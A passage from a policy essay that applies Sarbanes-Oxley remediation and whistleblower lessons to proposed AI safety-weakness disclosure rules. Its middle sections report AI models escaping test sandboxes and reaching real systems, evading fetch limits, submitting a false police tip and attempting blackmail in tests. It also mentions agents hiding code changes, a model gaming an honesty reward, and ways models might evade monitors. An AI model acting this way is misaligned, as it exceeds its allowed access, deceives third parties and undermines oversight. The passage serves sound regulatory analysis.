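Employees can raise both q and s, because they may know about a hidden weakness and have the messages that prove who else knew. Suppose ten employees know about a weakness, and each independently has a 2.2 percent chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.978^10, or about 20 percent. If better protection raised each person's chance to 6.7 percent, the chance of at least one report would be about 50 percent, raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so if the staff are afraid,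 the chance that any of the ten reports the weakness could be close to zero.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Employees punished for reporting can seek reinstatement and back pay. The US Supreme Court made such cases easier to win in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) by holding that employees do not have to prove their employer meant to retaliate. The Act also requires the board's audit committee to set up a channel for anonymous complaints about accounting. In 2010 Congress added rewards, and the SEC now pays tipsters 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million.

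SB 53 protects a smaller group of employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

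An engineer who discovers that alerts go to an abandoned inbox might not qualify for whistleblower protection, because maintaining the email system doesn't count as managing catastrophic risk. Even a member of the safety team might struggle to show that one broken alert poses a specific and substantial danger of mass deaths, and the company's silence about the fault usually breaks no law. Requiring companies to report weaknesses would partly solve this problem, because hiding one would become a violation that safety team members could report. Lawmakers would still need to extend protection to other staff and to contractors, who may run many of the tests.

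Rewards would help too, but only if penalties were larger. A reward of 10 to 30 percent of a $1 million fine is $100,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for an engineer who may lose a career and whose shares in the company could fall in value. For a $100 million fine, the reward would be $10 million to $30 million. Rewards that large could tempt an employee to wait while a weakness grew more serious, so the regulator should reduce them for anyone who delayed without good reason.

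Investigators can also accidentally discourage employees from raising concerns. The 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. Three weeks later, Alabama's subpoena ordered the company to identify every employee, officer and agent who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Alabama may want those people as witnesses, but complying would require OpenAI to compile a list of its internal critics. A regulator could instead ask for the complaints with the names removed and give employees a way to contact it directly.

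## Making sure reported weaknesses are fixed

Credit for reporting gives a developer a reason to admit a weakness, but it doesn't make the developer fix it. Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar gap, because Sections 302 and 404 require companies to disclose material weaknesses but don't set a deadline for fixing them.

### What counts as a repair

Before declaring a material weakness fixed, a company has to redesign the control, run the new version long enough to produce evidence, and test that evidence. Management may not report that the control is effective when the company has only written a new procedure.

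How long a company must wait to show that a fix works depends on how often the control operates. Suppose a company replaces a faulty quarterly review in October, and its auditor wants to see the new version work twice. The first review is at the end of December and the second at the end of March, so the company must still report the weakness in its year-end assessment, however good the new procedure is. If the control ran every day, the company would have 30 examples by the middle of November. A monitor on AI agents may run thousands of times a day, so a developer can often collect evidence faster than an accountant can.

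The auditor usually rechecks a weakness in the next yearly audit. A company that wants an answer sooner can pay for a separate check under PCAOB's *AS 6115*. The auditor gives an opinion on whether a specific weakness still exists on a date management chooses, without judging the rest of the company's controls. An AI regulator could copy this narrow check, but it should choose the date itself, because a developer might pick a week with little activity.

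### How many companies made the repair

Auditors' files also show how often companies repair faults that they never make public. *The Influence of Auditor and Client Section 404 Processes on Remediation* (Graham and Bedard, 2013) used data from several audit firms on deficiencies of every severity. Companies had repaired only about a quarter of the detected deficiencies by the end of the financial year. Some of the rest were probably too minor to be urgent, and a company that finds a fault late in the year has little time to repair and test it. Earlier testing would give companies more time.

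Companies had more reason to fix weaknesses they had disclosed publicly. Goh (2009), in *Audit Committees, Boards of Directors and Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, followed 208 companies that disclosed material weaknesses between July 2003 and December 2004. Of these, 76 (37 percent) received a clean audit opinion on their controls in their first Section 404 report, and another 73 (35 percent) received one in their second. The remaining 59 (28 percent) still had a material weakness at the second report, about a year or more after the original disclosure.

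The 28 percent includes companies that had fixed the original weakness but developed a new one, because Goh counted a company as repaired only when its controls as a whole passed. The figure leaves out 104 companies that had ended their securities registration or failed to file annual reports on time. Many of those may have been in worse shape, so the true share of unrepaired companies could be higher.

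Goh then estimated which characteristics went with a faster repair. The table converts the statistically significant estimates into odds.

| Characteristic | Odds of a faster repair |
|---|---|
| At least one severe weakness | 89% lower |
| Foreign operations | 69% lower |
| New finance chief with experience in the job, appointed within 12 months | 2.4 times as high |
| One more member on the audit committee | 1.8 times as high |
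| Return on assets 10 percentage points higher | 1.6 times as high |
| Share of independent directors outside the audit committee 20 points higher | 1.3 times as high |
| Share of audit committee members with experience of running companies 20 points higher | 1.3 times as high |

If a company would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of a quick repair, a severe weakness lowers that chance to about 10 percent. Goh mostly used "severe" for problems that affect the whole company, such as senior managers who override controls, and three-quarters of the sample had at least one. Bedard, Hoitash and colleagues (2012), in *Material weakness remediation and earnings quality*, also found that repair rates vary by type of weakness. A single deadline would therefore be too long for some weaknesses and too short for others.

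Audit committee members' experience of running companies had a detectable effect, but their accounting expertise did not. Goh suggests that the ability to supervise a repair may matter more than technical knowledge. That would be useful when choosing directors for an AI developer, but these results are only associations. Companies with independent boards may also have better staff or more patient owners. Goh checked whether the quick repairers had simply improved their boards after finding the weakness, but all three groups had made mostly similar improvements.

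Johnstone, Li and Rupley (2011), in *Changes in Corporate Governance*, linked the disclosure of material weaknesses with later turnover among directors and top managers, and the repair of those weaknesses with changes in governance. This fits the result for new finance chiefs, though a company serious about repair may both replace its finance chief and spend more on controls. Money also seems to matter. *The Impact of Sarbanes-Oxley on Internal Control Remediation* (2009) found that larger and more profitable companies were more likely to have repaired their 2004 weaknesses by 2005. Goh also found a link with profitability, but not with size.

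Hammersley, Myers and Zhou (2012) studied companies that failed to fix weaknesses they had already disclosed. *Material weakness remediation*, a paper in the Journal of Finance and Accountancy, reports that failure was more common when the weaknesses were pervasive and the company's operations were complex. Hammersley and her coauthors also found that companies that failed to fix their weaknesses tended to have higher audit fees, more audit opinions with warnings or reservations, and more expensive borrowing. Lenders and auditors may have been reacting to the unfixed weaknesses or to the disorder that had caused them. Either way, these companies had a financial reason to fix their weaknesses. Few AI developers share it, since a bank has little reason to charge a developer more for a loan because a monitor is broken.

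There is some evidence that the repairs were real. In *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation*, Ashbaugh Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2006) found that accruals were less reliable at companies with control deficiencies. Accruals are the parts of a company's profit that have not yet turned into cash, and they often rest on estimates. According to Goh, the same research found that fixing the deficiencies improved the quality of a company's reporting. AI safety has no comparable measure that an outsider can calculate from published figures, so a regulator would have to rely on retests.

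### Disclosing the same weakness for years

Some companies disclosed weaknesses instead of fixing them. In January 2019, the SEC announced settlements with four companies that had reported material weaknesses for seven to ten years in a row (SEC, 2019).

| Company | Years of disclosed weaknesses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grupo Simec | 10 (2008–2017) | $200,000 |
| Lifeway Foods | 9 (2007–2015) | $100,000 |
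| CytoDyn | 9 (2008–2016) | $35,000 |
| Digital Turbine | 7 (2011–2017) | $100,000 |

CytoDyn had published nearly the same wording every year. Lifeway announced three restatements from 2012 onward while its weaknesses remained unfixed. Even after SEC staff contacted them, the companies took months or years to fix their weaknesses. Grupo Simec had still not finished when it settled, and it had to hire an independent consultant. A senior SEC enforcement official said that disclosure "is not enough without meaningful remediation".

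CytoDyn's penalty was less than $4,000 for each year of disclosure, far less than one accountant's salary. The law firm Locke Lord did not expect the settlements to start an aggressive campaign against companies without such a long record of failure. The cases show that a company could comply with the duty to disclose for a decade without fixing its weaknesses. Four cases picked by an enforcement agency can't show how common this was, and Goh's figures suggest that most companies repaired their weaknesses within two reports.

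The SEC relied mainly on the separate duty to maintain controls, and did not accuse any of the four companies of hiding a weakness. If an AI law required only disclosure, a regulator would have no similar basis for acting against a developer that honestly reported the same weakness every quarter but never fixed it.

### Anthropic's repairs and the false police tip

Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell when a developer has fixed a weakness. On July 30 the company announced that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

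A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed the changes the company had made. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Now, when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a new classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused its hacking tests while it put the new measures in place and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Some training environments stayed off until staff could review them.

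On October 9 the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described four kinds of behavior by Claude on real systems:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on which pages it could fetch

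Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

In the best-documented case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic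 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic found it in its test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

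The false tip alone would probably not count as serious harm under the definition proposed earlier, but running commands on someone else's server could. The gap that allowed these behaviors was therefore probably reportable. If so, the early notice would have been due within 72 hours of discovery.

The classifier that Anthropic described in August would probably have missed a similar tip. It looks for models that escape or unexpectedly reach the internet, but Anthropic had deliberately given Haiku 4.5 access to live websites. The August fix addressed the accident that prompted it but left a related weakness unfixed. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards.

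Finding the full extent of the problem also took several attempts. For its July announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while collecting files for METR, it noticed transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth break-in, which dated from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The false police tip came to light 19 days after that assessment appeared. The wider search did not necessarily fail, since a false tip is less serious than a break-in, but it would have been premature to conclude from the search that Claude was behaving well on live websites.

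### What would show that the repair works

In October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a good interim limit because it removes the danger while Anthropic fixes the monitoring, and it gives staff who need live websites a reason to finish the work. The condition for lifting the limit is vague, but Anthropic could make it testable by saying how many misses it would tolerate and who would count them.

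The monitor should first flag all the known cases, but this is a weak test because the monitor's designers have already seen them. A better test would have models use imitation websites, cut off from the internet, with police forms, paywalls and faulty servers that the designers had not seen. The tester would count how often the monitor stopped a forbidden action before it reached the site, since an alert a minute after the model has sent a false tip is too late to prevent it.

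Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behavior less likely. This change needs its own test, because if a monitor blocks every attempt, the company may not notice that the model is trying just as often as before. The number of runs needed depends on how common the behavior was. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If that rate had not changed, the chance of 13 runs in a row without such actions would be (34/43)^13, or about 5 percent, so even a small retest could reveal a large improvement.

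Rare behavior is much harder to retest. Suppose a model sends a false form in one of every 10,000 runs. Without any repair, it would still have a 37 percent chance of sending no false forms in 10,000 test runs. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 30,000 runs. A developer with automated tests can do this, but the test pages must be realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would on a real site.

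One possible repair is to tell the model more clearly what is real. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. Clearer wording is easy to add and probably helps. But Anthropic reported that when it altered a transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The developer should therefore test new instructions like any other repair.

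### Deadlines, limits and retests

An AI rule should require the developer to name one person responsible for each repair. That person needs the authority to spend money and delay a release, because otherwise the job will fall to an engineer who can do neither. The result for new finance chiefs only weakly supports this requirement, but naming someone takes little effort, and the regulator will at least know whom to contact.

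The deadline should depend on severity. These figures are judgments that a regulator could adjust with experience:

| Weakness | Limit while it is open | Repair deadline | Who retests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could cause death or serious injury, and no other tested control covers it | Switch off the affected use within 24 hours | None, but the use stays off until a retest succeeds | Outside auditor |
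| Any other reportable weakness | Within 7 days, restrict use until tested controls cover the gap | 90 days | Outside auditor |
| Significant deficiency | None | 180 days, after which it becomes reportable | Internal auditor |

A deadline without an interim limit would leave too much risk. In the earlier example of a monitor that misses a tenth of attempts to steal a model's weights, the chance of a theft would be about 23 percent during a 90-day repair and about 8 percent during a 30-day repair. If the developer immediately limited outgoing data, as in that example, the chance over 90 days would fall to about 0.25 percent, and the developer would have time to repair the monitor properly.

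Interim limits make disclosure more expensive, which is a serious drawback. In the original example, a limit that cost $5 million in lost business would raise the necessary penalty for concealment from $260 million to $310 million. Limits should therefore be as narrow as safety allows. A developer whose classifier is off for one cloud company should shut off access through that company and keep the chatbot running everywhere else.

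Someone other than the engineer who wrote the fix should retest it, because that engineer tends to test the cases it was written for. The retester should reproduce the original failure, try variations on it and check that staff act on the alert, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June 2026. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, and required each repaired one to pass a new review. It still found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

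Once the developer has published a summary of a weakness, a public register should give its status:

- **Open:** the repair is unfinished or has not passed a retest.
- **Repaired:** an independent retest succeeded, on a stated date and with stated models.
- **Accepted:** the developer will not repair the weakness fully, and a named executive has explained why the remaining risk is tolerable.

Developers need the last category because some weaknesses have no known repair. But they could also use it for weaknesses that are merely inconvenient to fix, much as CytoDyn reused its wording for nine years. An acceptance should expire after six months, or sooner if the developer starts using a more capable model. To renew it, the executive would have to state what the company had tried since the last acceptance. The regulator should be able to refuse, and should always refuse if the weakness leaves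 a reasonable possibility of death or serious injury.

### When a new model undoes a repair

A repaired bank reconciliation usually keeps working until someone changes the company's systems, but an AI developer changes a central part of its system whenever it introduces a new model. With a new major model about every 110 days, a repair that took 90 days might apply to the newest model for less than three weeks.

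How far a new model threatens a repair depends on what the developer changed:

| Repair | How a new model could undo it | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Sending alerts to the right person | It probably couldn't, though it might cause more alerts than that person can read | On a fixed schedule |
| Closing a hole in a sandbox | By finding another hole | Have the new model try to escape, inside a second sandbox |
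| Monitoring a model's reasoning or actions | By behaving in ways the monitor has not seen, or hiding its reasoning | Repeat the whole test with the new model |
| Training a model to stop a behavior | By never learning the lesson, or learning it too narrowly | Repeat the old test and add new situations |

Repairs made through training are probably the least durable. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of some test scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Claude Haiku 4.5 and later models scored perfectly on the same test, but Haiku 4.5 also sent the false tip. The two behaviors are very different, so the tip doesn't show that the blackmail repair had failed. Still, the perfect score was poor evidence of good conduct elsewhere. Anthropic later published case studies of other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

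A fix made through training can also go wrong during the training itself. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, partly because the model had learned to game an honesty reward by piling on disclaimers and caveats.

A developer should keep the test for every repaired weakness and run it again before anyone, including its own staff, uses a more capable model. A developer that repairs ten weaknesses a year would have 30 tests to repeat after three years. Most could run automatically, but some would need specialists for several days, and the developer would want to skip those when a competitor was about to release a model. For weaknesses that could cause death or serious injury, the rule should prohibit the affected use of the new model until the model passes the test.

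The proposal to deny credit for repeat failures needs an exception, because a new model may defeat an honest repair. A developer that expected a full fine for this would have a reason to make the retest easy. The developer should keep its credit if it finds the failure in a required retest, before anyone uses the new model. The register would then change the weakness from "repaired" to "open" and keep its original date.

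## Which developers to cover and what compliance costs

Testing controls, paying auditors and repeating old tests for each new model would burden a small developer more than a large one. Small companies have complained of a similar imbalance under Sarbanes-Oxley since its early years. Congress and the SEC have responded by exempting more and more companies from the outside audit of controls.

### The growing list of exemptions

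The original cutoff was $75 million of public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. The SEC introduced it in 2002 to decide which companies had to file their reports faster, according to the agency's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). The SEC then repeatedly postponed Section 404 for companies below the cutoff, until Congress permanently exempted them from Section 404(b) in 2010.

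| Change | Companies exempt from the audit of controls |
|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Float below $75 million |
| JOBS Act, 2012 | Newly listed companies, for up to five years, if revenue stays below a limit (now $1.235 billion) |
| SEC rule, 2020 | Revenue below $100 million and float below $700 million |
| SEC proposal, May 2026 | Float below $2 billion, or less than five years of public reporting |

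The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) states that exempt companies must still maintain controls and have management assess them. The 2026 proposal, which the SEC had not adopted by the end of October, would end the audit for 1,596 companies, about 60 percent of those that now need one. The companies still subject to it would make up 19 percent of the total but 93.5 percent of all public float. The SEC argues that investors have relatively little money in the rest.

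The exempt companies also report the most weaknesses. In recent years, about 42 percent of companies in the SEC's smallest category reported at least one material weakness, compared with 16 percent in the middle category and 5 percent in the largest. About a quarter of the smallest had reported ineffective controls four years in a row. Much of this difference is probably due to the companies' size rather than the exemption.

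### What companies pay

Cunningham (2025), a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, told a House subcommittee in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* that larger companies spent an average of $7.3 million implementing the Act in the first years, and smaller ones $1.5 million. Recent compliance budgets average about $1.6 million a year.

Companies rarely disclose the cost of the controls audit alone, because auditors bill it together with the audit of the accounts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) therefore looked at 98 companies that had lost their exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies paid auditors for a trial run. The sample can't represent all companies, and some expect a much larger increase. One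 biotechnology company told GAO that its fees would double from $500,000 to $1 million and that its internal costs would rise by $400,000.

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent about $1 million to $1.3 million internally, while companies with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

The evidence is mixed on whether compliance costs fell with practice. *Audit costs, material weaknesses under SOX Section 404* (Foster, Ornstein and Shastri, 2007) found that fees jumped in the first year and fell little afterwards. A review of the research, *SOX after Ten Years*, concluded that costs had declined over the longer run. But a member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditor's time spent testing controls had risen from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's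 inspectors for the increase. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach had changed since 2007. An AI regulator should expect its inspectors to affect costs as much as the text of the law does.

### Companies on either side of the line

A cutoff creates a natural experiment. A company with a float of $77 million is probably much like one with $73 million, except that the rule applies only to the first. Peter Iliev used this comparison in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) and found that companies that had to comply reported lower accruals, which suggests more cautious accounting. They also faced substantial costs, and on balance the rule reduced the market value of small companies. At the time, companies below the cutoff were exempt from both management's assessment and the auditor's, so the result can't separate their effects.

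The comparison also assumes that companies don't choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found evidence that some do, in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (2009). Compared with other companies, those below the cutoff invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. Getting below the cutoff can be cheap. A company with a float of $78 million could do it by buying back a little over $3 million of its shares, and would avoid a recurring cost of several hundred thousand dollars a year.

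*Have the Effects of SOX Section 404(b) Compliance Changed Over Time?* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2020) followed companies near the audit threshold for longer. It found that the extra audit fees shrank until 2010 and then returned to their early level, while controls became more effective only in the early years. An earlier version, which the researchers summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, covered companies with floats of $25 million to $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Companies subject to the audit paid 50 percent more in audit fees and had 25 percent more overhead than exempt companies, but their accounts were no more reliable.

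The overhead figure looks too high to be the cost of compliance alone. For a company with $16 million of overhead, it would mean an extra $4 million a year, whereas Cunningham puts the average total compliance cost for smaller companies at about $1 million. The companies above the threshold probably differed in other ways, which also makes the finding of no benefit less certain.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay reached a different conclusion in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017). They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 but lost $719 million in later earnings because they did not fix weaknesses. They also estimated that a further $935 million fall in the companies' market value was delayed because investors did not know about the weaknesses. The delay mostly moved money from people who bought the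 shares before the fall to people who sold them, so it is fairer to compare the $388 million saved with the $719 million lost. Even that comparison depends on an estimate of how many exempt companies had undisclosed weaknesses.

A more recent study, which the SEC cites in support of its proposal, found no decline in the quality of controls or accounts among companies exempted in 2020. But it measured the quality of controls by the weaknesses that managers reported, which excludes any they failed to find. These companies had also had recent audits, and the SEC itself expects any deterioration to be gradual.

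Researchers also disagree about how the audit affects innovation. Allen (2025), another witness before the House subcommittee, argued that it may harm innovation at young companies of any size, citing lower research spending and fewer patents (quoted in Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). But *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* used the staggered start of Section 404 as a natural experiment and found no fall in investment or risk-taking at small companies that had to comply.

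### Controls built for the auditor

Cunningham's main objection is that companies came to design controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness". Auditors need documents, so companies produce controls that generate documents. Checking them takes hours that auditors could have spent on difficult accounting judgments, which are often the cause of restatements. Cunningham points out that companies still restated their accounts 479 times in 2024.

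The restatements are weaker evidence than they seem, because most come from companies that are exempt from the audit of controls (62 percent in 2023, according to GAO). But the objection about incentives doesn't depend on those numbers, and it applies to AI. Suppose a developer requires its on-call engineer to click "reviewed" within an hour of every alert. An engineer who gets dozens of false alarms will learn to click without reading. The control would still pass an audit of the records, which would show a click for every alert, even though it no longer stopped anything. An auditor who secretly triggered a few realistic alerts would discover the problem, so audits of safety controls should rely mainly on such tests and use records as supporting evidence.

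The accounting profession defends the audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026) argues that independent testing adds discipline and matters more as companies use AI to prepare their accounts. It accepts that the rules could be simpler but considers the SEC's new exemptions too broad. The profession also has a financial stake, since accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). Less self-interested support comes from a 2011 SEC staff study, which found that auditors' tests had generally led companies to disclose flaws that managers had not disclosed.

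Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies chose to have the audit in 2024, which suggests that most thought it wasn't worth the price. The SEC warns that companies may ignore benefits to outsiders when deciding. In AI, nearly all the benefit of finding a dangerous gap goes to outsiders, so low demand for voluntary audits would be weak evidence that they lack value.

### Compute, revenue or capability

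Exempting small companies from accounting rules makes sense because investors can't lose more than they put into a company, but the harm an AI model can cause isn't limited by its developer's size.

California's law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. All of them must publish release reports and report critical safety incidents, but only those with yearly revenue above $500 million need a framework and assessments of internal use.

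| Threshold | How a developer could stay below it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Stop just short, train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, or fine-tune another company's model | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Revenue | Postpone sales, or put the model in a separate company if the law ignores affiliates | Well-funded developers with nothing to sell yet |
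| Spending on compute, as in New York's original bill | Get computing power at a discount from an investor | Developers with unusually cheap chips |
| Capability | Test poorly or not at all | Abilities that nobody knows how to measure |

Compute is the easiest of these to verify, and a leading developer won't weaken its main model to save on audits. But the threshold will miss more models over time. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 10^25 in 2028, and the law would not cover the newer model.

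A developer's revenue is a poor guide to the danger it poses. The SEC designed its 2020 exemption partly for biotechnology companies, which may spend years on research before they sell anything. A young AI developer can be in a similar position. Safe Superintelligence, cofounded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. If it trained a frontier model, California's heavier duties would not apply until it had large sales.

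A disclosure rule should cover any developer whose model passes the compute threshold or matches the dangerous abilities of a model that does. Revenue should affect only how much auditing the developer must pay for. Testing for dangerous abilities would burden companies far from the frontier, so the regulator could require it only of those whose models score close to covered models on ordinary public benchmarks.

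An AI disclosure law also needs a way to keep its thresholds up to date. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a federal agency would need power to change which models and developers a law covers, because Congress can take years to amend a statute. But an agency could also use that power to reduce coverage. In accounting, Congress tied the 2010 exemption to categories that the SEC defines, and the SEC now proposes to redefine them in a way that would exempt most audited companies. Georgiev questions whether Congress gave the agency authority to go that far, and objects that the proposal would turn a temporary concession to new companies into a permanent default. An AI statute could let the regulator add developers by ordinary rule but set a minimum coverage that only the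 legislature can reduce.

### Internal and open-weight models

California's definition covers a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, even if it keeps the model in-house. But a developer below the revenue threshold could use a powerful model internally for a year without having to report anything unless a critical safety incident occurred. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, so a duty to report weaknesses should begin when a developer first lets a model run code or use outside tools.

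SB 53 applies the same thresholds to open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as to other developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left the requirement out.

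The definition of a reportable weakness proposed earlier needs an exception for developers of open-weight models. It counts a model running beyond its developer's control as serious harm, which would make every open-weight release reportable. Deliberately publishing weights should not count by itself. Reporting should depend on whether the developer's checks before release were sound, including tests of what the model can do after someone has trained its safeguards away.

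An open-weight developer can fix a weakness in its next version, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The public register should therefore list the weakness as unfixed in the old version indefinitely. The developer should also warn companies that host the model, since they can add their own filters.

### An estimate for two developers

No developer has yet complied with a rule like this, so any estimate depends on assumptions. This one assumes that a large developer has revenue of $20 billion, 100 safety controls and three major releases a year, while a small one has revenue of $50 million, 20 controls and one release. A day of staff time costs $2,500, and a day of an outside auditor's time costs $4,000. Each test of a control takes ten days of staff time, and each retest of an old repair takes four. Under the full duty, developers test every control four times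 a year.

| Yearly cost | Large developer | Small developer, full duty | Small developer, lighter duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing controls | $10.0 million | $2.0 million | $0.4 million (8 controls, twice a year) |
| Retesting old repairs | $0.9 million (30 per release) | $0.1 million (10 per release) | $0.1 million |
| Grading and reporting | $3.0 million (1,200 days) | $0.5 million (200 days) | $0.2 million (80 days) |
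| Internal audit | $4.0 million (1,600 days) | $0.5 million (200 days) | None |
| Outside audit | $8.0 million (2,000 days) | $1.2 million (300 days) | $0.2 million (50 days) |
| Computing power | $5.0 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
| **Total** | **$30.9 million** | **$4.8 million** | **$1.1 million** |

The full duty would cost the large developer about 0.15 percent of its revenue and the small one 9.6 percent. The least certain assumption is how long each test of a control takes. If each took 20 days, the large developer's total cost would rise to about $41 million.

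Comparing compliance costs with revenue exaggerates the burden on a small developer, though. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. The full duty would add about 3.5 percent to that cost. A company that can afford to train a frontier model is small only in its sales, so it has a weaker claim to an exemption than a small listed manufacturer.

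The table leaves out repairs and delays, which could cost more than all the listed items combined. If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, each week's delay postpones about $96 million of revenue. Large developers may therefore object more to having to retest a model before release than to paying the auditor.

### What a lighter duty should keep

A lighter duty for small AI developers should follow the model of the accounting exemptions, reducing the outside audit but not the company's own reporting. It should keep the signed statement of known weaknesses, the 24-hour and 72-hour notices, whistleblower protection, and the retest before a more capable model goes into use. These requirements cost little, and without them the regulator might never hear about a dangerous gap.

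The developer could drop its internal audit department and test only the controls that guard against death, serious injury or the theft of its weights. Once a year, an outside auditor would spend 50 days on the most important of these controls instead of examining the whole company. The regulator could choose which controls to examine, so the developer would not know in advance which to prepare.

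The concession should end as soon as a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, whatever the company earns. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days could release 16 during the five years allowed to newly listed companies. Under the SEC's proposal, the full rules also wouldn't apply until a company's float had been above the threshold for two years in a row. That protects companies from a brief jump in their share price, but a model's dangerous ability doesn't go away when the market falls. A developer should move to the full duty within weeks of finding such an ability, and until its first full audit, it should limit the model to uses that its tested controls can cover.

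## Testing whether the requirement works

Suppose an AI regulator receives 60 reports of safety weaknesses in the first year of a disclosure rule and 30 in the second. Developers may have halved their weaknesses, or they may have had 100 in both years and reported 60 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the second. The report counts would be the same either way, so a legislature that wants to know whether its rule works has to measure something else as well.

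### Two decades of counts

Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) covers many years of reporting under Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley and gives the share of reports each year in which a company's controls were judged ineffective.

| Financial year | Auditors' opinions | Reports by management only | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 15.8% | – | 16.0% |
| 2006 | 9.7% | – | 10.8% |
| 2007 | 8.0% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
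| 2010 | 3.5% | 32.3% | 19.3% |
| 2014 | 6.0% | 40.8% | 23.1% |
| 2021 | 6.2% | 42.7% | 24.6% |
| 2022 | 7.6% | 39.9% | 24.4% |

Companies repaired many faults in the years up to 2010, but that may be only part of the reason the auditors' column seems to show success over that period. The PCAOB also relaxed its standard in 2007, and Rice and Weber found that a shrinking share of companies with weaknesses reported them.

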